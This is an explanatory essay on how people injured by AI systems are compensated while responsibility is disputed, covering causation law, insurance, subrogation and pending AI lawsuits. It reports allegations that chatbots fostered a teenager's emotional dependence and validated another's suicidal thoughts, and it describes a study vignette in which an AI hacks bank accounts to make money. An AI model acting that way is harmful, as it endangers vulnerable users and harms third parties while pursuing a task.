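# Paying people injured by AI systems while responsibility is still in dispute

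## Why does a dispute over causation leave the injured person unpaid?

When an AI system contributes to an injury, several organisations are usually involved. A developer built the system, a deployer put it to use, and others may have supplied data, sensors or maps. Many of them carry liability insurance, which pays other people for losses that the policyholder is legally responsible for. The injured person can claim against any of these organisations, but each can reply that someone or something else caused the injury. Under ordinary injury law, none of them has to pay until it admits liability or a court finds it liable, which can take years, and the injured person's hospital bills fall due in the meantime.

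Governments and insurers faced the same problem earlier with cars, vaccines and medical implants, and developed several ways to pay injured people before settling who was responsible. Some people hold insurance that pays for their own injuries, whoever caused them. Some statutes name one insurer that must pay first and let it recover the money later. Courts can order payments on account, public funds can pay when nobody solvent is left to do so, and legislators can tell courts to presume causation once the claimant proves simpler facts. How much these methods would help someone injured by an AI system depends on where an ordinary claim stalls.

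In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist's losses total 60,000 (in any currency), including 20,000 in medical bills. Of the total, 15,000 falls due in the first three months. The robot's operator blames the software supplier, which blames a map update.

### What the cyclist has to prove

A claimant usually has to prove fault or a defect, then causation, then loss. Fault means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In product liability, the claimant has to prove a defect in the product instead of carelessness. The civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, and the outcome is all or nothing. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that the operator's carelessness caused the fall, the cyclist recovers the full 60,000, but at 45% the cyclist recovers nothing.

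Courts deciding causation start with the but-for test. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the test in two steps: the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. For the first step, a judge has to imagine the same street with a properly checked map in the robot and decide whether the cyclist would still have fallen. If nobody can explain why the software steered as it did, it is hard to say what better software would have done.

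### Whether the robot did it, and who pays if it did

Disputes over causation are of two kinds. In a dispute over factual causation, the parties disagree about whether the AI system caused the harm at all. The operator might say that a cyclist had already skidded on a wet tram rail, or that the claimant's shoulder injury came from an old fall. If the operator is right, it owes nothing for that harm, and any early payment covered a debt that did not exist.

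In an allocation dispute, everyone accepts that the system caused the harm, but the parties disagree about which of them must bear the cost. The dispute between the operator and the supplier over the map is an example. The cyclist has no stake in the answer, and an old legal rule, joint and several liability, keeps claimants out of such disputes. Wrongdoers who cause the same indivisible injury each owe the full compensation, so the claimant can collect it from one, who then seeks a contribution from the rest. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, a law firm's commentary, gives the example of an English hospital trust that uses a diagnostic tool bought from an outside developer. The trust cannot defend the patient's claim by blaming the developer, but it can claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute, and the patient need not wait for the result.

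So a dispute over how to divide liability can wait without harming the claimant, as long as at least one party certainly owes the money. Often it isn't certain that anyone does. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant although its makers tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. The robot clearly caused the injury, but if all the companies took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails against every one of them. The cyclist could likewise find that none of the three possible defendants owes anything. Many American states have also cut back joint and several liability, so a defendant may owe only its own share. In those states, how much the claimant can collect, and from whom, depends on how liability is divided.

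### Why AI makes both disputes harder

The Law Commission lists many steps in producing and running an AI product, including collecting data, training a model, building a product around it, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task), testing, release and monitoring. A different company, in a different country, may carry out each step. The Commission writes that it is "presently unclear" what duty each company owes to the person at the end of this chain.

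The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a consultation response from lawyers who act for claimants in the UK, gives the example of a fridge that catches fire. The manufacturer has the money to show that the fault lay in an AI component, so the claimant must turn to the maker of the chip, who is probably abroad. If the fridge ran on an extension cord, the claimant also has to rule out the cord, which adds a dispute over what caused the fire to the dispute over who is liable. If a software update came shortly before the fire, the claimant probably has no access to the software, even though they still have the fridge.

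The evidence can also change, because a company may retrain a system after an accident. The version that hit the cyclist in March may no longer be running when an expert examines the system in November. An expert can repeat an accident on a test bench with an older rule-based program, which gives the same output for the same input, but a modern trained system may give different outputs. Even with an exact copy, the expert needs the sensor readings from the moment of the accident, which are in logs that the operator or supplier holds. The Law Commission expects that a victim will probably need expensive experts, and that companies may withhold what those experts need by claiming it is a trade secret.

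English courts have some ways to deal with gaps in the evidence of causation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on technology law, published its view of the existing rules in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the taskforce suggests that experts can sometimes fill a gap in the evidence by experiment, and that a court may read the claimant's evidence generously if a developer should have kept records but did not. The statement does not bind any court, and a generous reading helps only claimants who can afford to go to court.

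A full inquiry may not settle the matter either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test vehicle in Arizona in 2018, where even a detailed investigation may not establish whether the cause was failed human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or wider flaws in the AI system. The same work argues that courts can still handle AI by adapting existing law, and this argument has some merit. Courts have dealt with long supply chains before. In the leading English-language case on negligence, which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, responsibility fell on the producer rather than the retailer.

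Software can also leave a better record than a human driver's memory. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts treat the log of exchanges between a user and an AI agent as the main evidence of where things went wrong. A log helps the cyclist only if somebody kept it and hands it over. Yao also points to a California statute, AB 316, which stops defendants from using the system's autonomy as a defence on its own, but the operator can still say that the supplier was at fault.

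People's judgments about causation also depend on how the story is told. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. They rated the system's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user in the story had ordered the hacking, another group rated the user at 82 and the system at 62. People held the user less responsible when the story included the developer. These were online vignettes about financial loss that supplied every fact, and the facts in real disputes are less clear. But the results suggest why each defendant can hope that its own account will persuade someone.

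### From notice to payment

The cyclist's lawyer notifies the operator of the claim, and the operator passes it to its insurer. The insurer first asks whether the policy covers the event, and the claim can stop there. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that the same loss can be described as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and that each description points to a different policy. The comparison relied on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what they pay in practice, but the overlap lets an insurer argue that someone else should pay.

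If the policy applies, the insurer investigates fault. It asks the supplier for logs, waits, and may then deny liability by blaming the map. The cyclist can then claim against the supplier, and after that against whoever made the map. An insurer that accepts fault can still dispute the amount, or send the cyclist to its own doctor and dispute the injury. The insurer does not have to prove anything at the time it denies a claim. The burden of proof stays with the cyclist, who has to sue, obtain documents, pay experts and get through a trial and perhaps an appeal before a reluctant defendant must pay.

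Insurers do not always delay as a tactic. The Independent Review Office of New South Wales handles complaints about workers' compensation insurers. Its *Delay in Determining Liability Update Report* (2025) lists insurers' need for more information, poor case management and poor communication among the common causes of late decisions.

Even so, delay gives a defendant an advantage over a claimant without savings. Suppose the case will take two years and the cyclist has a 70% chance of winning, making the expected award 42,000. The cyclist has to borrow the 15,000 that falls due early, at 25% a year. After two years the cyclist will owe about 23,400, including roughly 8,400 in interest, whatever the judge decides. On average, then, accepting any offer today above about 33,600 is better than waiting. A cautious person would accept less, because waiting carries a 30% chance of no award and a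 debt of 23,400. The insurer, earning 5% a year, would have to set aside about 38,100 now to meet the expected award, before legal costs, so it saves money by settling for 34,000. A cyclist with savings could refuse that and hold out for something near 42,000.

Interest on court awards and the defendant's own growing legal bill reduce this advantage. The sum also shows only the incentives, not how often insurers act on them. *Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation* (Savych and Neumark, 2024) analysed more than 950,000 American claims with over seven days of lost work. It used late first payments to help isolate the effect of hiring a lawyer, and found that lawyers substantially raised the benefits workers received. An insurer that pays late may therefore drive a claimant to a lawyer and pay more in the end. But the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warns that people hurt by AI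 systems will struggle to find a lawyer, because uncertainty over causation makes their cases a very large risk for any firm. Its members have an interest in easier rules, but they also decide which cases to take.

### What waiting does to claimants

The best-known research on this followed a random sample of injured patients admitted to Australian trauma hospitals between 2004 and 2006. Six years later, the researchers interviewed 332 who had claimed compensation for transport or workplace injuries. About 34% reported high stress from working out what they had to do for their claim, 30% from delays, 27% from the number of medical assessments and 26% from the amount they received. Highly stressed claimants were more anxious and depressed, and scored 6.9 points worse on a disability scale where the average for the whole group was 8.1. When the researchers adjusted for each person's vulnerability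 to stress, these differences shrank, but most of them remained.

*Compensation Seeking and Disability After Injury*, a 2015 paper by the same team (O'Donnell, Grant and colleagues), found that people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression three months after the injury later found claiming more stressful, and that this stress was associated with greater disability at six years. The evidence for the second link is weaker, because the interviewers asked about stress and disability in the same conversation, and a person still in pain may remember claiming as more stressful. Among claimants, 37% reported no stress at all, and 13% still had incomplete claims after six years.

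Administrative records contain actual dates, so they don't rely on workers' memories. *The Association Between Time Taken to Report, Lodge, and Start Wage Replacement* covers 71,607 workers' compensation claims from 2007 to 2012. Delay at every step, from filing to first payment, was associated with higher odds that the worker would still be drawing wage replacement after 52 weeks. *Association between workers' compensation claim processing times and work disability duration* (2019) uses population-level Australian claims and also finds that workers stayed off work longer when their claims took longer to lodge and decide, even after adjustment for the injury, the worker and the workplace.

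The obvious objection is that sicker people have slower claims. The 2019 analysis gives this some support, since claims for mental and neurological conditions took longer to process than claims for fractures, and adjusting for the type of condition does not remove differences in severity within each type. *Effects of seeking compensation on the psychological health and recovery* (2020), a study of 2,019 people with traffic injuries, tested a related point, whether claiming itself does harm. The 709 who claimed had worse injuries and health from the start. After adjustment, claiming was still associated with somewhat more post-traumatic stress and poorer functioning, but not with more depression, and differences in current functioning fully accounted for the link with distress. The study concludes that claiming is "not necessarily harmful" to psychological health.

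That result weakens the broad claim that compensation makes people ill. It is less direct evidence about delay, because it comes from comparing people who claimed with people who did not, rather than fast claims with slow ones. The records allow that second comparison, and the association holds at each stage, so some effect of waiting is plausible. But nobody in these studies assigned claimants to wait, so the share of the harm caused by delay itself is unknown. Most of the 332 hospital patients claimed under a Victorian transport scheme that pays without proof of fault, so their experience is weak evidence about people who, like the cyclist, would have to prove fault first.

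## How long do people harmed by AI systems wait today?

The best evidence of how long people wait comes from lawsuits, because courts record the dates of claims and verdicts. The four examples below are all from American courts, and none has yet led to a payment whose amount and date are both public.

The oldest case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2026). George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver's negligence, not the car's design, caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict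 over Autopilot crash*). The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant as punishment.

Two other cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October. Her suit alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her suit in January 2026, and ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four cases in other states. The filings disclose no terms and contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026),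 so the settlement does not establish what caused the death.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents say that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) accuses OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, of negligence and of selling a defective product. Metz, in Bloomberg, quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that OpenAI's reply "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, for violating ChatGPT's terms and conditions.

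In the most recent case, a ChatGPT user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Families filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions.

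| Case | Injury | Suit filed | Latest known stage | Payment | Cause, according to the claimants | Cause, according to the defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict August 2025, upheld February 2026; appeal pending in August 2026 | None reported | The design of the car | The driver's negligence |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement in principle, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No admission |
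| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Before trial, grouped with similar suits | None reported | A chatbot that validated suicidal thoughts | Others, including Adam Raine's own breach of the terms |
| Tumbler Ridge suits v. OpenAI | February 2026 | From April 2026 | Pending | None reported | Failure to report a flagged account | Disputes the claims about its decisions |

Garcia reached a settlement almost two years after her son's death and about 15 months after filing. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the parties then had another 90 days to complete it or reopen the case. Angulo and the Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict. The case number on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which supports Tesla's appeal, shows that they sued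 in 2021, so at least a year and eight months passed before the lawsuit began. These intervals do not measure the time to first payment. A health insurer or the driver's motor insurer may have paid something much earlier, and the suit against Tesla would not show it.

### Why some cases end sooner than others

In both Garcia's case and the Raines', a jury would have to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a teenager's life, so the difficulty of proving causation doesn't explain why Garcia has settled and the Raines have not. The Raines' suit has run for a little over 15 months, about as long as Garcia's had when it settled, so it is too early to call it slow.

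The number of similar claims is a clearer difference. Character.AI and Google could settle five suits together, at a cost they could estimate. Lawyers said at a July 2026 hearing that the suits accusing ChatGPT of leading people to harm themselves could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A defendant facing that many suits has to consider that whatever it pays one family becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Keeping the terms secret only partly helps, because the same law firms often represent several families.

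Courts sometimes also manage similar claims together. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge put 12 ChatGPT suits, including the Raines', under common management and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that seven sets of plaintiffs requested this with OpenAI's support, while the Raines opposed it. Supporters argued that using one judge could avoid duplicated work and inconsistent rulings. But during the pause nobody could file a motion to force the other side to hand over evidence. Six months later the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Later claimants may well be paid sooner because they will inherit the evidence and rulings, but the families who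 sued first bear most of the delay.

New legal questions can also lengthen the wait. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If courts agree, product liability law would not apply and the families would have to prove carelessness. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes this as a central question in the group of suits, which had grown to 33 by December 2026. Few appeal courts have ruled on such questions, so the losing side has good reason to appeal, and a family that wins at trial could still have to wait for the higher court.

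Some defendants ask to pause a case or move it to a different forum. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the two deaths led to separate suits against OpenAI in state and federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause his case until the state case ended. The judge refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Microsoft did get a pause in Battle v. Microsoft, a suit over its Bing chatbot. The plaintiff filed in July 2023, and 15 months later the court paused the case for arbitration, a private process used in place of a trial.

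Large punitive awards can also delay ordinary compensation. In Benavides, punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only those damages, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) want the appeal court to throw out the whole verdict, so the $42.6 million in compensation for the victims' losses is also still in dispute.

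### The people missing from court records

Four cases are too few to give a typical waiting time, and these four are unusual because they involve deaths, famous companies and lawyers willing to take on a new kind of claim. There is no court record when a company privately pays for a broken wrist within two months, or when an injured person never finds a lawyer. The usual wait among people who receive money is therefore probably shorter than the table suggests, though an unknown share of those harmed receive nothing. Most of the cases are also unfinished, and the longest waits are the last to end, so an average of the table would be misleading.

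Part of the wait comes before any lawsuit, so a table that measures waits from the filing date would leave that part out. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after using ChatGPT. His family told reporters that they went three months without information while Lebanese security forces investigated his devices, and his father reached American lawyers only later.

Larger counts of AI harm don't measure how long people wait for money. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which deepfakes and copyright disputes dominate and the businesses that deploy AI systems barely appear. Dividing the lawsuits by the incidents would not give the share of victims who sue, because one incident can lead to many suits and most incidents may lead to none. Even with data on waiting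 times, copyright cases would be a poor guide to injury cases, because copyright owners have no hospital bills to pay while they wait.

The near absence of deployers fits the four cases in the table, since Tesla built the car and its software, and OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public. Disputes like the cyclist's in the earlier example, where an operator blames its software supplier, have almost never reached a verdict in this small record. Such claims may be rare, companies may settle them privately, or injured people may prefer to sue the best-known developer, but the counts do not show which explanation is right.

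### Liability as American policy

In autumn 2026 the US administration was relying on lawsuits and existing law to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and to "remedy any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not.

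It remained unclear who would have to pay. Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was "unsettled" whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

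Supporters of this policy mostly want to deter careless companies, and delay matters less for deterrence. Fear of a $243 million verdict may make a company more careful, even if the verdict comes six years after the crash. But the same verdict does much less for someone who needs rehabilitation this year. Making developers liable without changing when they pay would not solve that problem.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Attorneys general act for the state, so injured residents will usually still need to bring their own claims. A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but it covers only discrimination claims over automated decisions, and someone still has to work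 out the percentages in each case.

### When the victim shares the blame

A claimant who proves that a company was at fault can still lose part or all of the award for having been careless too. Suppose the cyclist, whose losses come to 60,000, was riding without lights, and a jury assigns the cyclist 20% of the fault. Under comparative negligence, the award falls by 20% to 48,000. A few American states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim reduces the award to zero. Many others reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault, but deny it entirely once that fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

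With a 50% threshold, a cyclist who is 49% at fault receives 30,600, and one who is 50% at fault receives nothing. That last percentage point reduces the payment by 30,600, compared with 600 for each point below it. A defendant whose case is close to the threshold therefore has a strong reason to keep arguing about the victim's behaviour instead of settling.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal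 person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, participants learned rules about compensation, and a calculator showed them what their percentages would mean in money.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system at least once. One put 65% of the fault for the lost data on the system and none on the company that deployed it, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved its share to people other than the company. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a loss of 100,000, the increase in the victim's share would cut the compensation from 90,000 to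 75,000.

Of 97 responses that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) ended with a larger share for the victim, the user or both, and the victim's share rose in 40 of them. Some increase is expected, because removing one of four parties raises the others' percentages even if their proportions stay the same. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 responses (27%) still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. The 27% figure is the better measure of whether people shift blame away from companies, but any increase in the victim's share matters for compensation, whatever its cause.

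In the weight-loss case, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored a warning to see a doctor. Ordinary comparative negligence would pay that victim 36% of the loss, but a rule that denies payment to victims with 50% or more of the fault would pay nothing. Learning about thresholds and similar all-or-nothing rules seldom led participants to change their answers enough to preserve a victim's payment. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% without giving a new reason, while another raised it from 33% to exactly 50%. Real juries may protect victims more. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of verdicts, which found that juries in states with a 51% threshold were less likely to put victims above 50% than juries in states without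 one, although those states may differ in other ways.

The experiment is limited evidence about trials. Participants decided alone, from short descriptions, and heard no lawyers or experts. The researchers wrote the cases to fall near the thresholds, so the results don't show how often real claims fall near them. Every group that divided the fault a second time was told to leave out the AI, so some of the change may have come from participants reconsidering their first answers.

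Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would help a victim whose award depends on a user with no money. It would not help in the 23 responses where blame moved to the victim alone, and victims would still have to wait for a settlement or a verdict before collecting from anyone.

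## Can the injured person's own insurer pay first?

Many injured people already have insurance that pays without a settlement or a verdict. *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (Hanson and Logue, 1990) defines first-party insurance as cover that people buy against their own losses, such as health insurance. The insurer owes the money under its contract with the injured person. It must check that a covered loss happened, but nobody has to prove that someone else was careless.

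First-party cover, such as the injured person's health insurance, can pay even when the parties dispute whether the AI system caused the harm at all. For the cyclist hit by the delivery robot, the hospital would typically send its bill to the health insurer, which would check that the policy was in force and covered the treatment. The insurer would then pay the bill minus any excess (the part of a loss that the customer agrees to bear, called a deductible in the US). A broken collarbone costs the same to treat, and the insurer owes the money, whether the operator or the software supplier caused the fall or the cyclist simply skidded on a wet tram rail, so the insurer can pay before anyone has seen the robot's logs.

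Income protection insurance replaces part of a person's earnings, usually after a waiting period, once a doctor certifies that the person can't work. In some American states, motor policies include personal injury protection, which pays medical bills and some lost earnings after a car crash, whoever caused it. This cover may not help the cyclist, because the policy's definition of a motor vehicle may not include a delivery robot.

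Cover for fraud and cyber losses is less simple, because these policies usually define the loss by how it happened. If a parent sends money to a scammer who has cloned their daughter's voice, a policy that covers theft by a hacker may exclude the loss because the parent chose to make the payment. Leung and colleagues found the same labelling problem in business insurance. The victim does not have to prove who was responsible, but may still have to argue with their own insurer about the cause. An exclusion for losses "caused by AI" would create the same argument in any other policy.

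Health plans don't always pay first either. *Trends and Practices in Healthcare Subrogation* (Brien and Panis, 2013), a report for the US Department of Labor, describes two approaches. Under "pay and pursue", a plan pays the bills and looks for a responsible third party later. Under "pursue and pay", the plan stops paying when it learns that a third party was involved, and tries to work out that party's liability before it pays any more. An exclusion clause allows this. A cyclist with such a plan could still have to wait while the operator and the supplier dispute responsibility.

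### What the cyclist's own insurance leaves out

Of the cyclist's 60,000 in losses, health insurance pays at most the 20,000 in medical bills. Income protection might replace some lost earnings, but no ordinary policy pays for pain and suffering. Rosenberg and Adediran explain in *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks* that people are unwilling to pay premiums to insure losses that money cannot repair. Such nonmonetary losses account for about half of claimants' awards and settlements, according to a 2002 industry estimate they rely on.

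The excess, or deductible, is usually a smaller gap, but the customer has to pay it immediately and may not get it back. *Where's my Deductible?* (Wickert, 2015) surveys the car insurance rules in all 50 American states. When an insurer recovers money from the person responsible for a crash, state law determines how much of the deductible it must return to its customer.

People without insurance get nothing from this route. In countries with public health care, people can get treatment without a policy, but compensation for lost earnings often depends on having one. First-party cover can pay the most urgent bills quickly for many people, while the rest of the claim goes through the ordinary process.

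### How the insurer gets its money back

After paying, the insurer can take over the injured person's claim against whoever was responsible for the loss, which is called subrogation. The insurer also takes on any weaknesses in the claim, so if the cyclist could not have proved that the operator was careless, the insurer can't either, and it bears the cost. This right usually comes from the policy or from general law, though British legislation gives insurers of automated vehicles a specific right of recovery.

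An insurer can also wait for its customer to win compensation and then ask for repayment. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Health and Disability Insurance Subro Chart* (2018) shows that in California a health insurer cannot pursue the wrongdoer directly, but can claim reimbursement from its customer's settlement. This can feel different to the injured person, because the insurer that paid the hospital bill is now asking them for money.

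Insurers first have to find the cases where someone else may be liable. According to Claims Journal (2015), an early specialist named Rawlings, working for the insurer Humana, found 200 such cases in his first month by reading paper claims. In 1987 he spent two days looking up billing codes for broken bones, head trauma and similar injuries so that a Humana employee could print a list of likely cases. Software now does this search. According to Brien and Panis, health plans typically investigate only above some threshold, such as $500, and start by asking the patient what happened. If the patient does not reply and the bills reach perhaps $2,000, an outside lawyer may write. Many plans hire recovery firms, which typically keep a percentage of what they collect.

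### Who is repaid first?

Suppose the health insurer pays the cyclist's 20,000 in medical bills, and the cyclist later settles with the robot's operator for 45,000. The two payments total 65,000, which is 5,000 more than the cyclist's 60,000 loss. Under the made-whole rule, an insurer can take money back only after its customer has received full compensation, so it would take the extra 5,000 and leave the cyclist with 60,000. If the insurer has the right to be repaid first, it takes 20,000 and leaves the cyclist with 45,000.

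| Rule | Insurer takes back | Cyclist keeps from the settlement | Cyclist's total, including the paid medical bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-whole rule, losses valued at 60,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Made-whole rule, losses valued at 45,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Insurer repaid first | 20,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Law forbids recovery | 0 | 45,000 | 65,000 |

The second row shows a weakness of the made-whole rule, which depends on what the cyclist's losses were worth. A settlement makes that harder to determine, as PropertyCasualty360's *Subrogation and the right to be made whole* (2016) points out. The cyclist may have accepted 45,000 for a claim worth 60,000 because the evidence about the software was weak. But *Insurer, Insured and Priority in Recovery Proceeds* (2010), a guide by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, treats a binding settlement as essentially fixing the value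 of the claim. On that view, the losses were only 45,000, so the insurer recovers everything it paid and the made-whole rule does not protect the cyclist. This is likely to matter in AI cases, where doubts about causation push people to settle for less than they lost.

In many states, insurers can also remove the made-whole rule through clear policy wording, but PropertyCasualty360 reports that courts disagree about whether a standard phrase allowing recovery "in the event of any payment" is clear enough. In Colorado personal injury cases, an insurer cannot remove the rule by contract, according to a state-by-state survey by the law firm White and Williams.

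Many Americans get health cover through an employer, and state laws against subrogation may not protect them. Connery's *Personal Injury Victims as Insurance Collection Agents* explains that ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, overrides those laws. This matters most when the employer pays claims from its own funds instead of buying insurance.

James McCutchen had a plan of this kind through US Airways. In 2007 a driver lost control of her car and hit his, and the plan paid $66,866 for his treatment. He later recovered $110,000, but only $10,000 came from the driver. The other $100,000 came from his own motor insurance, according to Thomas in *Supreme Court Holds Clear Plan Terms Control Equitable Remedies*. After his lawyers took 40% plus expenses, McCutchen had less than $66,000 left. The plan demanded the full $66,866, which would have left him worse off than if he had never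 pursued compensation.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that the plan's terms took priority over general principles of fairness. But the terms did not mention lawyers' fees, so the court made the plan bear a share of them. PLANSPONSOR quotes the court as saying that a contract should not be read to let an insurer "free ride on the beneficiary’s efforts". This protection depends on the plan's terms not addressing lawyers' fees. Law360's *High Court ERISA Ruling Backs Sanctity of Plan Language* (2013) described the decision as good for employers' plans overall.

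Legal fees would also affect how much the cyclist keeps. If a lawyer takes a third of the 45,000 settlement and the insurer then takes its full 20,000, the cyclist keeps only 10,000 in cash. If the insurer pays its share of the fee, it recovers about 13,300 and the cyclist keeps about 16,700.

Income protection insurers can create the same problem less visibly, by reducing future benefits instead of asking for money back. The IIPRC Consumer Advisory Committee, which speaks for consumers in a joint body of American state insurance regulators, objected to an industry proposal that would let insurers cut disability benefits after a successful injury claim, even if the claimant had not been fully compensated. Public insurers can be more generous. Ohio's workers' compensation fund generally puts the claimant's interests before its own recovery, according to a review by Deloitte Consulting.

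### Arguing after the claimant has been paid

When two insurers disagree about who should bear a loss, they often arbitrate instead of going to court. Arbitration Forums, a non-profit that insurers founded in 1943, runs the largest such service in the United States. In 2025 its members filed 1.1 million arbitration disputes and 2.3 million subrogation demands, together worth almost $27 billion. Its arbitrators are claims professionals from the member companies.

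Typically, a driver's own insurer pays for the repairs and then claims the cost from the other driver's insurer. The two companies may disagree about fault, the percentage of liability or the amount, but the driver already has the money. Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolves Record $2B in Inter-Insurance Company Disputes* (2008) reported that more than 80% of disputes between insurers involved car collisions. According to Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolved Record Number of Inter-Insurer Claims Disputes in 2011* (2012), Arbitration Forums resolved nearly 520,000 disputes worth more than $2.4 billion in 2011, which works out at about $4,600 each. Its chief executive said the service saved the industry more than $700 million a year in litigation costs.

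This is good evidence that insurers can settle huge numbers of allocation disputes without keeping customers waiting, but it is weaker evidence about disputes involving AI. People who handle car claims can judge a collision at a junction fairly quickly, but few of them could tell whether a map update or a badly trained model made a robot turn. Membership is open to insurers and self-insured companies, so a large AI developer could join, but a supplier that has not joined would still have to be sued or persuaded. The cyclist's claim for the other 40,000 would also remain open, since the health insurer's dispute concerns only the money it paid.

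### Geistfeld's case against making people pay twice

Some reformers want AI companies to pay without proof of fault. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI systems strictly liable. The bill would also void contracts that force other companies to cover a developer's liability, so a developer could not use its terms of business to shift that liability to a robot operator.

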